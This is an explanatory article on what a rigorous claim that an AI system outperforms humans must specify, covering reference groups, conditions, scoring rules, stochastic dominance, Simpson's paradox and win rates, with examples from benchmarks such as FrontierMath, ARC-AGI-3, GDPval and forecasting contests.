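# When One Can Rigorously Say an AI System Outperforms Humans

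## What a claim that AI outperforms humans must specify

Comparison with people is one of the oldest ways to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI). In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Watson beat two of the strongest players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and programs later surpassed the best human players of Go and shogi. Researchers now run similar contests in medicine, programming, forecasting and persuasion, and the public often hears the results summarized as "AI outperforms humans" or described as "superhuman".

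People act on claims that AI outperforms humans. A hospital may buy a diagnostic system because of one. Under some definitions, calling a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) amounts to claiming that it outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. AI developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or take other action. Human experts are a natural reference point for those levels. Yet a system is often better than people in some circumstances and worse in others, so one set of results can support several claims of quite different strength.

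A claim that AI outperforms humans must specify the task, the conditions, the human reference group, the score, and the rule that combines many results into one verdict.

### The five parts of a claim

Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model reached a correct or close-to-correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases, against 55% for physicians. The task was to name a diagnosis from a medical profile and patient history, which is much narrower than examining and treating a patient. The conditions were those of an emergency room, with little information available. The reference group was "physicians", a word that covers both trainees and specialists with thirty years of experience. The score counted close-to-correct diagnoses as successes, and the rule for deciding who did better was to compare the two averages.

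The gap of twelve percentage points between the two averages is large, and there is no reason here to doubt it. But the gap could be the same even if the model were much better than humans at common complaints and somewhat worse at spotting sepsis, and a hospital would want to know whether that is the case.

One of the five parts is the task, which Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, formally defines as a family of instances (such as mazes of various sizes and layouts) with a distribution that sets how often each instance occurs. Each attempt at an instance receives a score, and the system's performance on that instance is its expected score. Burden then imagines a version of Deep Blue that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Its average result would depend almost entirely on how often it played amateurs. The party making the claim usually chooses that mix of opponents.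 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this party can also widen or narrow the set of tasks after seeing the results. The paper adds, fairly, that this is a concern about who certifies the claim, not evidence that the measured result is false.

A condition is a circumstance that can change who does better, such as the type of case, the time limit, the opponent, the lighting or the tools available. Testers hold some conditions equal for both sides. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for giving people and machines the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. Testers vary other conditions on purpose to see where each side does better, and a claim based on the results must specify how much weight each of those conditions gets.

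The human reference group is the set of people with whom the AI system is compared. In chess, the choice of group hardly matters, because the best programs are better than the average player, the average grandmaster, and anyone who has ever lived. A typical serious player has a rating of about 1500, the highest-rated human in 2025 stood at 2837, and the best programs are near 3700. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, puts the expected win rate of an AI system over the strongest human player of all time at 98.8%.

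Radiology is a less clear case. CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, beat three of the four radiologists in its developers' comparison, but not the best one. It was presumably also better than 99% of humanity, since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists. Whether that makes it superhuman depends on the definition, and writers use different ones. The newsletter One Useful Thing has used "superhuman" for performance better than most humans, while *Relative ability*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reserves it for an AI that always wins.

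A claim can compare the system with a distribution of people instead of a single human level. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting, for each of ten mental faculties, the percentage of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education that the system outperforms. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) likewise want each result to correspond to a proportion of the whole human distribution, rather than a single figure for "the average person" or "the expert".

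The reference group can also be a team, which can reverse the result. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) tested GPT-4o, by now an old OpenAI model, on reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The model averaged 90% correct over 100 runs, while 17,680 people averaged 71%. The paper then compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4o runs, taking the most common answer to each photograph as the group's answer. Human groups reached an estimated accuracy of 99.8%, compared with 95.9% for groups of GPT-4o runs. People make different mistakes, so voting cancels many of them, while repeated runs of one model gain less from voting.

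A claim must also specify how answers are scored, because the scoring rule can change which system comes first. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of AI models on 200 radiology cases that gives zero for "I don't know" and penalises confident mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on that measure, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on plain accuracy, nearly matching human experts. The source of the correct answers matters too, because when human experts write the answer key, a system that sees something they missed loses marks for it. Chess avoids this problem. Manheim observes in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that chess programs can play one another, which lets testers measure strength far beyond any human's.

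Some reporting standards already cover much of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people were in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. It also asks for the summary statistic, with a justification if the statistic for humans is neither the mean nor the one used for the model. This last request concerns the rule, the last of the five parts. Readers tend to overlook the rule because an average seems to need no justification.

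### Four systems, four verdicts

An average score can hide tests on which humans still do better. An older example is SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tests of English language understanding. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place in its overall ranking, and many people concluded that machines had become superhuman at understanding language. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the ten tests separately and found that the best systems outperformed humans on six. One of the top five systems scored −0.4 on a diagnostic test where humans scored 76.6. Those systems are long obsolete, but people still routinely compare AI with humans by averaging scores across tests.

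The effect of a rule is easier to see from the full score distribution, which records how often each score occurs. A distribution may cover people, repeated runs of a system, tasks or conditions, and anyone making a claim has to state which. (In the emotion test above, the human distribution covered people and the model's covered repeated runs.) The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the same information as F(x), the share of scores at or below x. If a quarter of the scores are 50 or less, then F(50) = 0.25. Where high scores are good, a lower CDF is better, because a smaller share of results falls at or below any given score.

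Four rules for comparing a system's distribution with the humans' will matter here, from the weakest to the strongest:

- The average criterion: the system's mean score, under stated weights for the conditions, is higher than the humans' mean.
- Second-order stochastic dominance: whatever fraction of its worst scores one takes, their average is at least as high as the average of the same fraction of the humans' worst scores, and for some fraction it is higher.
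- First-order stochastic dominance: at every score level the system is at least as likely as humans to exceed it, and at some level more likely.
- Condition-by-condition dominance: the system is at least as good as humans in every condition and better in at least one.

Suppose there are four equally weighted conditions, scored from 0 to 100. Each contestant has one score per condition, so the distributions are of scores across conditions. The four systems are invented.

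| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Mean | Strongest criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 65 | |
| System A | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.5 | Average |
| System B | 70 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 77.5 | Second-order dominance |
| System C | 95 | 75 | 65 | 60 | 73.75 | First-order dominance |
| System D | 45 | 65 | 75 | 92 | 69.25 | Condition-by-condition dominance |

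System A has a perfect score in three conditions and the highest mean by a wide margin. But it also has the lowest score in the table, 30 in a condition where humans score 40. Because of that score, it meets only the average criterion, and its worst quarter is worse than the humans' worst quarter.

System B has no such weak spot. It averages more than humans over each one's worst quarter of conditions (70 against 40), worst half (72.5 against 50), worst three quarters (75 against about 57), and all conditions (77.5 against 65), so it has second-order dominance. It lacks first-order dominance because it never scores above 85, while humans reach 90 in one condition out of four, so only a human has a chance of meeting a required score of 88.

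In ascending order, System C's scores are 60, 65, 75 and 95, each higher than the corresponding human score in the list 40, 60, 70 and 90. If the condition is not known in advance, C is therefore at least as likely as a human to exceed any given score. In condition 4, however, humans score 90 and C scores 60, so someone who knows they are facing that condition should choose a human.

Only D beats people everywhere, and it does so by 5 points or fewer. Its mean is the lowest of the four systems.

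Ranking the systems by strength of claim therefore reverses their ranking by mean, from A, B, C, D to D, C, B, A. The numbers were chosen to produce this reversal, and it need not happen. A system that scored 100 in all four conditions would rank first both ways. But the example shows that a large lead in the mean is no evidence for any of the stronger claims. System A has the highest mean, yet its results give the least support for saying without qualification that it is better than people.

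The average criterion also differs from the other three in that it gives a total order, since of any two means, one is higher or they are equal. The dominance rules give only a partial order, which may leave two things incomparable, with neither above the other. A and the humans are incomparable under both kinds of stochastic dominance, because A's low score of 30 keeps it from dominating them and their lower mean keeps them from dominating A. A system's failure to dominate humans therefore does not by itself imply that humans are better.

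### Which claim implies which

The four criteria form a chain. Condition-by-condition dominance implies first-order dominance, which implies second-order dominance, which implies a mean at least as high.

Each criterion implies the next. If D scores at least as well as humans in every condition, then D exceeds any given mark, such as 70, wherever humans do, so D's share of scores above that mark is at least as large as theirs. If C's scores, sorted in ascending order, match or beat the humans' at every position, then the average of C's k lowest scores is at least as high as the average of the humans' k lowest, for any k. Second-order dominance requires the average to be at least as high for every fraction of the worst scores, including all of them, so it implies that the system's mean is at least as high as the humans'.

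*Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* (2017) states that second-order dominance implies a mean at least as high, so the last implication can fail when the means are equal. A system that scored 65 in all four conditions would have second-order dominance over the humans in the table because its scores are steadier, but its mean would equal theirs. Under the strict wording of the average criterion, it would not outperform them on average. None of the implications holds in reverse, as A, B and C show.

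The chain also requires that humans and the system face the same mix of conditions, which is often not true of real data. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) proves the point for two AI models, one of which correctly answers every question that the other does. Under any fixed mix of questions, the better model scores at least as high. But people decide what to ask a model partly from what they believe about it, and if they bring the better model the questions it cannot answer, it can score lower. The same can happen to D. If a hospital sends D mostly hard cases, so that 70% of its work falls in condition 1 and 10% in each of the others, D's recorded average is 54.7. Humans with an even mix still average 65, so they appear to outperform D in the records even though D beats them in every condition.

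A second trap arises when the scores being compared are means. The table gives each contestant one number per condition, but in practice that number is an average over many people or many runs. A higher mean in every condition does not guarantee dominance when the individual scores are pooled. Suppose every person scores exactly 40 in condition 1, while D scores 0 on half its runs and 90 on the other half. D's mean there is still 45, so it still has the higher mean in all four conditions. But an eighth of D's pooled scores are now zeros, and no human scores below 40, so D meets the average criterion but neither kind of stochastic dominance.

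*Asymptotic Stochastic Comparison of Random Processes* (2021) writes the CDF of a mixture as the weighted sum of the separate CDFs, F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … . If the system's CDF is at or below the humans' at every score within each condition, its weighted sum is also at or below theirs. A higher mean within each condition does not guarantee that the system's separate CDFs are at or below the humans', so the weighted sums can cross.

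Individual scores at the top of the scale can also violate dominance. GPT-4o outscored humans by an average of 19 points on the emotion test, and Akben and colleagues found no significant evidence against either kind of stochastic dominance. Yet at least one of the 17,680 people answered every item correctly, while none of the model's 100 runs scored above 97%, so a human in that sample was more likely than GPT-4o to get a perfect score.

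## Choosing the humans, the tasks and the conditions

The right human reference group depends on the decision the claim is meant to inform. A company considering automating a job needs a comparison with the people who do that job now, working with their usual tools. For someone who wants to know whether a system is generally intelligent, a comparison with ordinary adults is more useful. The system can also be compared with the best individual or with a team. These groups can score very differently, and even one group's results can yield several "human baselines", depending on how one combines them.

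### One competition, several human baselines

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, held a competition at MIT to see how well people do on FrontierMath, its collection of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. About forty subject experts and exceptional undergraduates competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code but not use AI. Epoch gave the same problems to o4-mini, the OpenAI model that then scored highest on FrontierMath.

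The teams generally solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, or three to six each, and averaged 19%. o4-mini solved five, or 22%, so it beat the average team but not the best one. If a problem counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, humans scored about 35%.

Epoch also wanted a baseline for the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch reweighted the results by difficulty, which raised all the scores.

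| Way of counting | Humans | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Best team | 26% | 22% |
| Any of the eight teams | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | 37% |
| Any of the eight teams, reweighted | 52% | 37% |

Reweighting raises the average human team's score to 30% and o4-mini's to 37%, which puts the model ahead. When Epoch ran o4-mini on the full benchmark, however, it scored 19%, not the predicted 37%. Comparing that 19% with the humans' 30% would misleadingly put the average team far ahead, because only the human score has been adjusted. Epoch doubted the adjustment itself, and suspected that the easier competition problems were easy even for their difficulty level.

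Another weakness of the pooled figure of 35% is that it grows with the number of teams. If every team had an independent 19% chance at every problem, the eight together would solve about 81% of them (1 − 0.81⁸). The actual figure was much lower because the teams mostly solved the same problems. Still, humans had eight tries at each problem and o4-mini had one, and models also gain from extra tries. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test on the 48 hardest problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six in a single run and eight across two runs. The average team score of 19%, by contrast, probably understates what a fully staffed team could do, because no team had an expert in all four of the competition's advanced fields. Epoch settled on 20% to 30% as the likely human level on the competition problems.

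Current models score far above all of these baselines. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on this version's Tiers 1 to 3, from which the competition problems came, and 88% on the harder Tier 4. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a newer test of 68 Erdős problems, questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were all open in August 2026. An ordinary human baseline makes little sense there, because nobody had solved any of them when Epoch set the test.

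Even the reference group "experts with their usual tools" changes from month to month. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. The MIT teams, who had to work without AI, are therefore becoming less representative of working mathematicians. Allowing AI would fix that, but the test would then measure whether mathematicians with AI do better than AI alone.

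### The best player, the median player and "100% solvable"

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests, had to choose between exceptional and typical people as the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of 135 puzzle games without instructions, and a player's score depends on how many actions they take on each level, relative to the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best human tester on each level. But on at least one level, a lucky early choice could decide who took the fewest actions, and ARC Prize then switched to the median player.

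That median sets a higher standard than a median of everyone who tried. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* specifies that it covers only the people who completed the level. In the 25 games for which ARC Prize has published full results, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize also describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, which is true in the sense that each game was beaten by at least two people.

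The same confusion can arise with the older ARC-AGI-2. Its leaderboard lists a human score of 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on LessWrong, explains that this means at least two people solved at least part of every task. The post's author knew of no individual who had scored 100% on the tasks used for ranking AI systems. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report that individual human attempts succeeded 62% of the time. An AI system that scores 80% on such a test is below the listed human score but well above the success rate of individual human attempts.

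### Equal conditions and varied ones

Giving both sides the same conditions is hard because people and AI systems work so differently. For example, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 70.3% with another. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap, 97.5% against 49.8%.

The two setups differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the history of a long game so that the model can keep using it. The dispute over which to use began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 7.8% on the official setup because the software discarded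 its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for the adapted harness. ARC Prize replied that a single standard setup, without settings specific to one company, keeps comparisons between models fair.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different comparisons. A common minimal interface makes sense for ranking models from several companies, but the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since a person on move fifty still remembers what they were thinking on move forty-nine. So 100% is the better figure for a claim comparing the model with humans, provided the claim names the setup. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

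Another setup gives the model tools that the human testers lacked. When GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, it wrote search programs, planners and models of the game for each environment. ARC Prize's testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that a better harness then makes the same model count as more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

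Withholding tools from the humans can create a large performance gap. Margondai and colleagues describe a test by Microsoft-affiliated researchers in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, the cases were unusually difficult, and the testers barred the physicians from using search engines or consulting colleagues. The system was clearly much better than an unaided generalist at such cases. But a hospital would use it to replace or assist physicians who can look things up and consult a specialist, and the test included no physicians working under those conditions.

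Sometimes it is better to vary a condition than to equalize it, and time is the clearest case. RE-Bench, published by the evaluation organization METR in 2024, sets machine-learning research tasks for human experts and for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves. In the original results, as Margondai and colleagues recount them, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when each had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Testing at only one of those time limits would have supported a conclusion that the other limit contradicts. Epoch AI describes a pattern in machine-learning tasks that would produce such a reversal, in which people keep improving with more time while AI performance levels off.

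Those figures describe the agents of 2024. METR also found, in work that Margondai and colleagues cite, that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows more than tenfold in two years. If agents still fall behind people at some time limit, that limit is probably much longer than it was in 2024. The sensible way to find out is to test at several limits, including the longest that the real work would allow.

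A comparison that gives humans and an AI system equal time can still give them unequal budgets. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or at least $139 a game, since it covered at most 135 games. For that money ARC Prize could have had at least seven people try each game and kept the best result. Whether that would be a fairer comparison depends on whether the user is short of time or money.

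Practice and incentives affect how well people perform. ARC Prize let each tester see a game only once, to measure learning rather than existing skill. Its bonus for each finished game gave testers a reason to keep trying. The MIT mathematicians competed for prizes of up to $1,000. By contrast, the human baselines for some well-known language tests came from poorly paid online workers. Declerck and colleagues found a rate of $3.60 an hour on one test and no stated rate on another, where people got 18.2% of simple true-or-false judgments wrong. A system that beats workers who are rushing through a task for low pay may not beat people who are trying.

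### How the tasks and the answer key can favor the system

FrontierMath covers more fields than any one mathematician knows, so a model's breadth of knowledge gives it an advantage separate from its reasoning ability. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning, so it picked seven problems that a bright undergraduate could attempt and sixteen that matched the participants' specialties. Epoch noted that this choice helped the humans. The choice would have been wrong for a claim about how useful a model is to someone with questions from every part of mathematics, because breadth is a large part of that usefulness.

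Humans and AI systems should be tested on the same tasks, but for years this was not standard practice. The language tests that Declerck and colleagues examined in 2023 scored systems on every question but often scored humans on only a small sample. People answered 300 of 1,400 questions on one test, 500 of 3,000 on another, and only about 3% of the questions on a yes-or-no test. Apart from sampling error, a small sample can be easier or harder than the full test. The tests also combined human answers in different ways. Most used a majority vote among several people, while one averaged individual scores, so some "human baselines" measured the performance of small groups rather than individuals.

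Contamination is a more serious problem, and it can only help the system. It occurs when a model has seen test questions or their answers in training, so when it answers correctly, it may be answering from memory. Declerck and colleagues cite an experiment that tested BART, an early language model, on factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. Margondai and colleagues report a sign of memorization in later programming tests. Given only a description of a bug, models could name the file containing it far more often for software projects in the SWE-bench benchmark than for other projects.

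Benchmarks usually guard against contamination by keeping questions private, and comparing results on private and exposed questions can show whether exposure helped. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held out the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from that access, they should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of the 20 held-out ones and three of the other 28. These results show no sign of an unfair advantage, although the numbers are small.

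A faulty answer key can favor either the humans or the AI system. In one reading test that Declerck and colleagues examined, the key marked "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect for the same question, though no careful person would answer that way. A system trained on thousands of similar questions can learn patterns in the key, including patterns in wording that are unrelated to meaning, and gain marks that a better reader loses.

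Errors in FrontierMath had the opposite effect and made models look worse than they were. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A flawless mathematician would score about 67% if the answer key were wrong for a third of the problems. The finished correction addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and models' scores rose. The MIT competition took place before the correction, so its teams and o4-mini may also have lost marks for correct answers.

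For new tests, Burnell and colleagues propose private questions and an independent audit of both the tasks and the results. They also propose varying the format, because people and AI systems can each do unusually well or badly on one style of question. Finally, they would include tasks that people find easy but AI systems find hard. These tasks matter for the stronger criteria, because a tester who leaves out the conditions where humans do best can make a system appear to dominate.

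### Ordinary adults or experts

Burnell and colleagues chose a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education as their baseline, to capture the range of human ability while still testing knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood. Their framework distinguishes a system that beats the median person in all ten mental faculties, which would probably do well in many real-world settings, from one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, which could match almost anyone in the sample. They considered the stricter requirement of matching the sample's best score, but the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate.

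The main argument for using experts as the comparison group is that many tasks are specialized. Most adults would solve none of the FrontierMath problems, so a system that solved one in twenty would outperform nearly everybody but be useless to a mathematician. A percentile among ordinary adults also cannot distinguish a competent radiologist from an outstanding one, because both would rank near the top. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to cover the full range of human ability, and they would want more scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a 99th-percentile result.

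Comparing AI systems with experts raises its own problems, because the word "expert" covers so many kinds of people. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized themselves, as Margondai and colleagues recount. The physicians who averaged 20% on the difficult cases were also experts. Persuasion researchers have even separated experts into several classes.

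Using a different expert for each field also creates a problem, because a panel of specialists is a much stronger opponent than any one person. A system could lose to the relevant specialist in every field and still outperform every individual human across all the fields. Experts are the natural choice for testing a claim that AI can do a particular job or reach a particular dangerous ability. The representative sample is better for a claim about general intelligence, because a panel of specialists only imitates the generality that an individual person has.

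### What to report

Readers can correct for many of these choices if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that companies' reports may describe a model as above the human average without defining how expert those humans were. Besides details of the sample and how the testers recruited it, the standard asks for three things that bear directly on fairness:

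- every difference between the test that humans took and the one that the model took
- how the testers elicited the humans' performance, which in practice means their instructions, time, training and pay
- if there is no human baseline, the reason for its absence and some other point of comparison, with an explanation

The rest of the checklist covers the system and the test. A report should give the exact model version, any active safeguards, the techniques used to get the best performance from the model, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. It should also include results under alternative testing conditions, which would cover a case like ARC-AGI-3's two setups. For the answer key, the report should state who or what produced the grading criteria and how the developers checked them.

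Companies' reports did not yet fully meet the standard when it came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. It suggested that developers could make easy improvements by copying one another's best practices. However, the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could follow it and still make an unfair comparison, for example by testing its model against tired undergraduates.

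Declerck and colleagues would add the individual human answers. A reader who disagrees with the choice of statistic could then calculate another one, or find the gap between the best and worst participants. ARC Prize has published step-by-step records of all 342 attempts at its public games, and Epoch released its competition results in a spreadsheet. Without individual results, outsiders can often check only the average criterion. If a report had given only the MIT teams' average of 19%, readers would have seen that o4-mini was ahead but could not have known that the best team had beaten it.

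## Comparing averages and win rates

The simplest way to compare an AI system with people is to average the gaps between their scores. Call the system's mean score in condition 1 a₁ and the humans' h₁, and give the condition a weight w₁, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weighted mean difference is then

Δ = w₁(a₁ − h₁) + w₂(a₂ − h₂) + …

and the system meets the average criterion if Δ is above zero.

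Someone has to choose the weights, and a different choice can change the sign of Δ. System A, from the table of four invented systems, trails humans by 10 points in condition 1 and leads them by 40, 30 and 10 in the others. Under equal weights, Δ is 17.5. If the other three conditions keep equal weights, A stays ahead until condition 1 makes up about 73% of the work. System D leads in every condition, so its Δ is positive under any weights. The choice of weights can change the verdict only for a system that is better than humans in some conditions and worse in others, as most systems are. A test with no stated weights is still weighted by its mix of questions. If it contains 300 coding questions and 100 legal ones, coding counts for three-quarters of the total score.

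### How the mix of cases can reverse a result

The formula for Δ gives both sides the same weights. In records from real use, the weights often differ, so System D could look worse than humans it beats in every condition. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones correctly, while doctors manage 90% and 50%. The hospital mostly uses the AI for cases that look difficult, so only 20% of the AI's cases are easy, compared with 80% of the doctors' cases. Overall, the AI diagnoses 67% of its cases correctly and the doctors 82% of theirs.

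| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Share of easy cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Doctors | 90% | 50% | 80% | 82% |

The AI is better at both kinds of case and 15 points worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to weight both sides' results by the same mix of cases. On the AI's mix, doctors would score 58%, 9 points below the AI's 67%. The AI trails by 15 points in the records because its harder mix would lower the doctors' score by 24 points, which outweighs its 9-point lead. On the doctors' mix, the AI would score 88%, 6 points above their 82%. The 9-point lead is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to keep the AI on its present cases, and the 6-point lead to a hospital considering giving it the doctors' cases.

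Case mix can also make a system look better than it is. An AI that scored 85% on easy cases and 45% on hard ones would be worse than the doctors at both. But if 80% of its cases were easy and 80% of theirs were hard, its overall score would still be higher, at 77% to their 58%. Crash rates per mile raise the same problem when self-driving cars and human drivers use different roads.

Reweighting corrects only for recorded differences. If the AI's "hard" cases are harder than the doctors' "hard" cases, the adjusted comparison is still unfair. Giving both sides the same cases, or assigning cases at random, avoids this. The categories must also describe the cases as they were before either side began work. Otherwise, an AI that mishandles easy cases until they become hard could look good within each category, and the overall total would be the better guide.

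### How often, and by how much

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the system does better than the humans. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports a win rate for Samaya, a startup that predicts companies' quarterly earnings. Its AI beat Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50, or 80%. That is impressive, but an investor would also want to know how far off the AI was the other ten times.

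A system can beat humans on most tasks and still have the lower mean score. Suppose it wins nine tasks by 1 point each and loses the tenth by 20. Its win rate is 90%, but its mean difference is (9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1 points. A freelancer bidding for ten separate contracts would be happy with that record, since the best proposal gets the whole contract however narrow its lead, but an insurer covering the cost of mistakes would prefer the humans because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins.

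Win rates are popular because a judge only has to say which of two essays, for example, is better, without scoring either. One extreme result also cannot dominate the rest. But win rates can form a cycle. Suppose that on three tasks a model scores 3, 1 and 2, specialists score 2, 3 and 1, and generalists score 1, 2 and 3. The model beats the specialists on two of the three tasks, the specialists beat the generalists on two, and the generalists beat the model on two. Means cannot form such a cycle, and in this example all three means are 2.

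Counting correct choices also ignores how much each choice matters. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise more money. The projects were still raising funds, so nobody could look up the answer, and the models had the same information as the managers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs in the right order, against roughly 60% for the best human. But the sums raised varied by orders of magnitude, and the measure treats misordering two projects that raised similar sums the same as misordering one that raised very little and one that raised a great deal. An investor's profit could depend mostly on avoiding the second kind of error.

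### Results on paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Its score is the share of projects on which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

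That is a large improvement in about a year, but the professional's work was still better on 58.7% of projects. By this measure, the best listed model does not yet outperform freelancers. It may still be worth using if an attempt costs little and the client can tell good work from bad, because the client can try the AI first and pay a freelancer when it fails. The score doesn't distinguish near misses from unusable work, so it is a poor guide to the average quality of the work.

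OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with an experienced professional's, without knowing which is which, and may call a tie. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 won about 50% of these comparisons outright and won or tied 70.9%. Both "beats professionals half the time" and "matches or beats professionals 71% of the time" accurately describe this result. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of about 60%.

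Win rates for single occupations deserve more caution than the overall win rate. GDPval's public set has 220 tasks, or five per occupation, so reversing the result of one task would change an occupation's win rate by 20 percentage points. Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, each also counts equally toward the overall win rate, although some employ far more people than others.

### Two verdicts on forecasting

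Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events, ran two contests in the summer of 2026 whose results seem to conflict. AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In the other contest, a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, competed against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question. This was a statistical tie, because if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

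On a question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the Pros is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to yes. A gap of 0.26 points would result if the Pros gave 70% to things that then happened and the bots gave 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, equivalent to the Pros giving 70% and the bots 57%.

Even a small gap in a forecasting score can matter, because much of what happens is hard for anyone to predict. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which prediction markets for sports beat a simple statistical model by only 0.4 percentage points, half what the model had gained from knowing the two teams' records. But 0.26 points is tiny by the standard of the same contest a year earlier.

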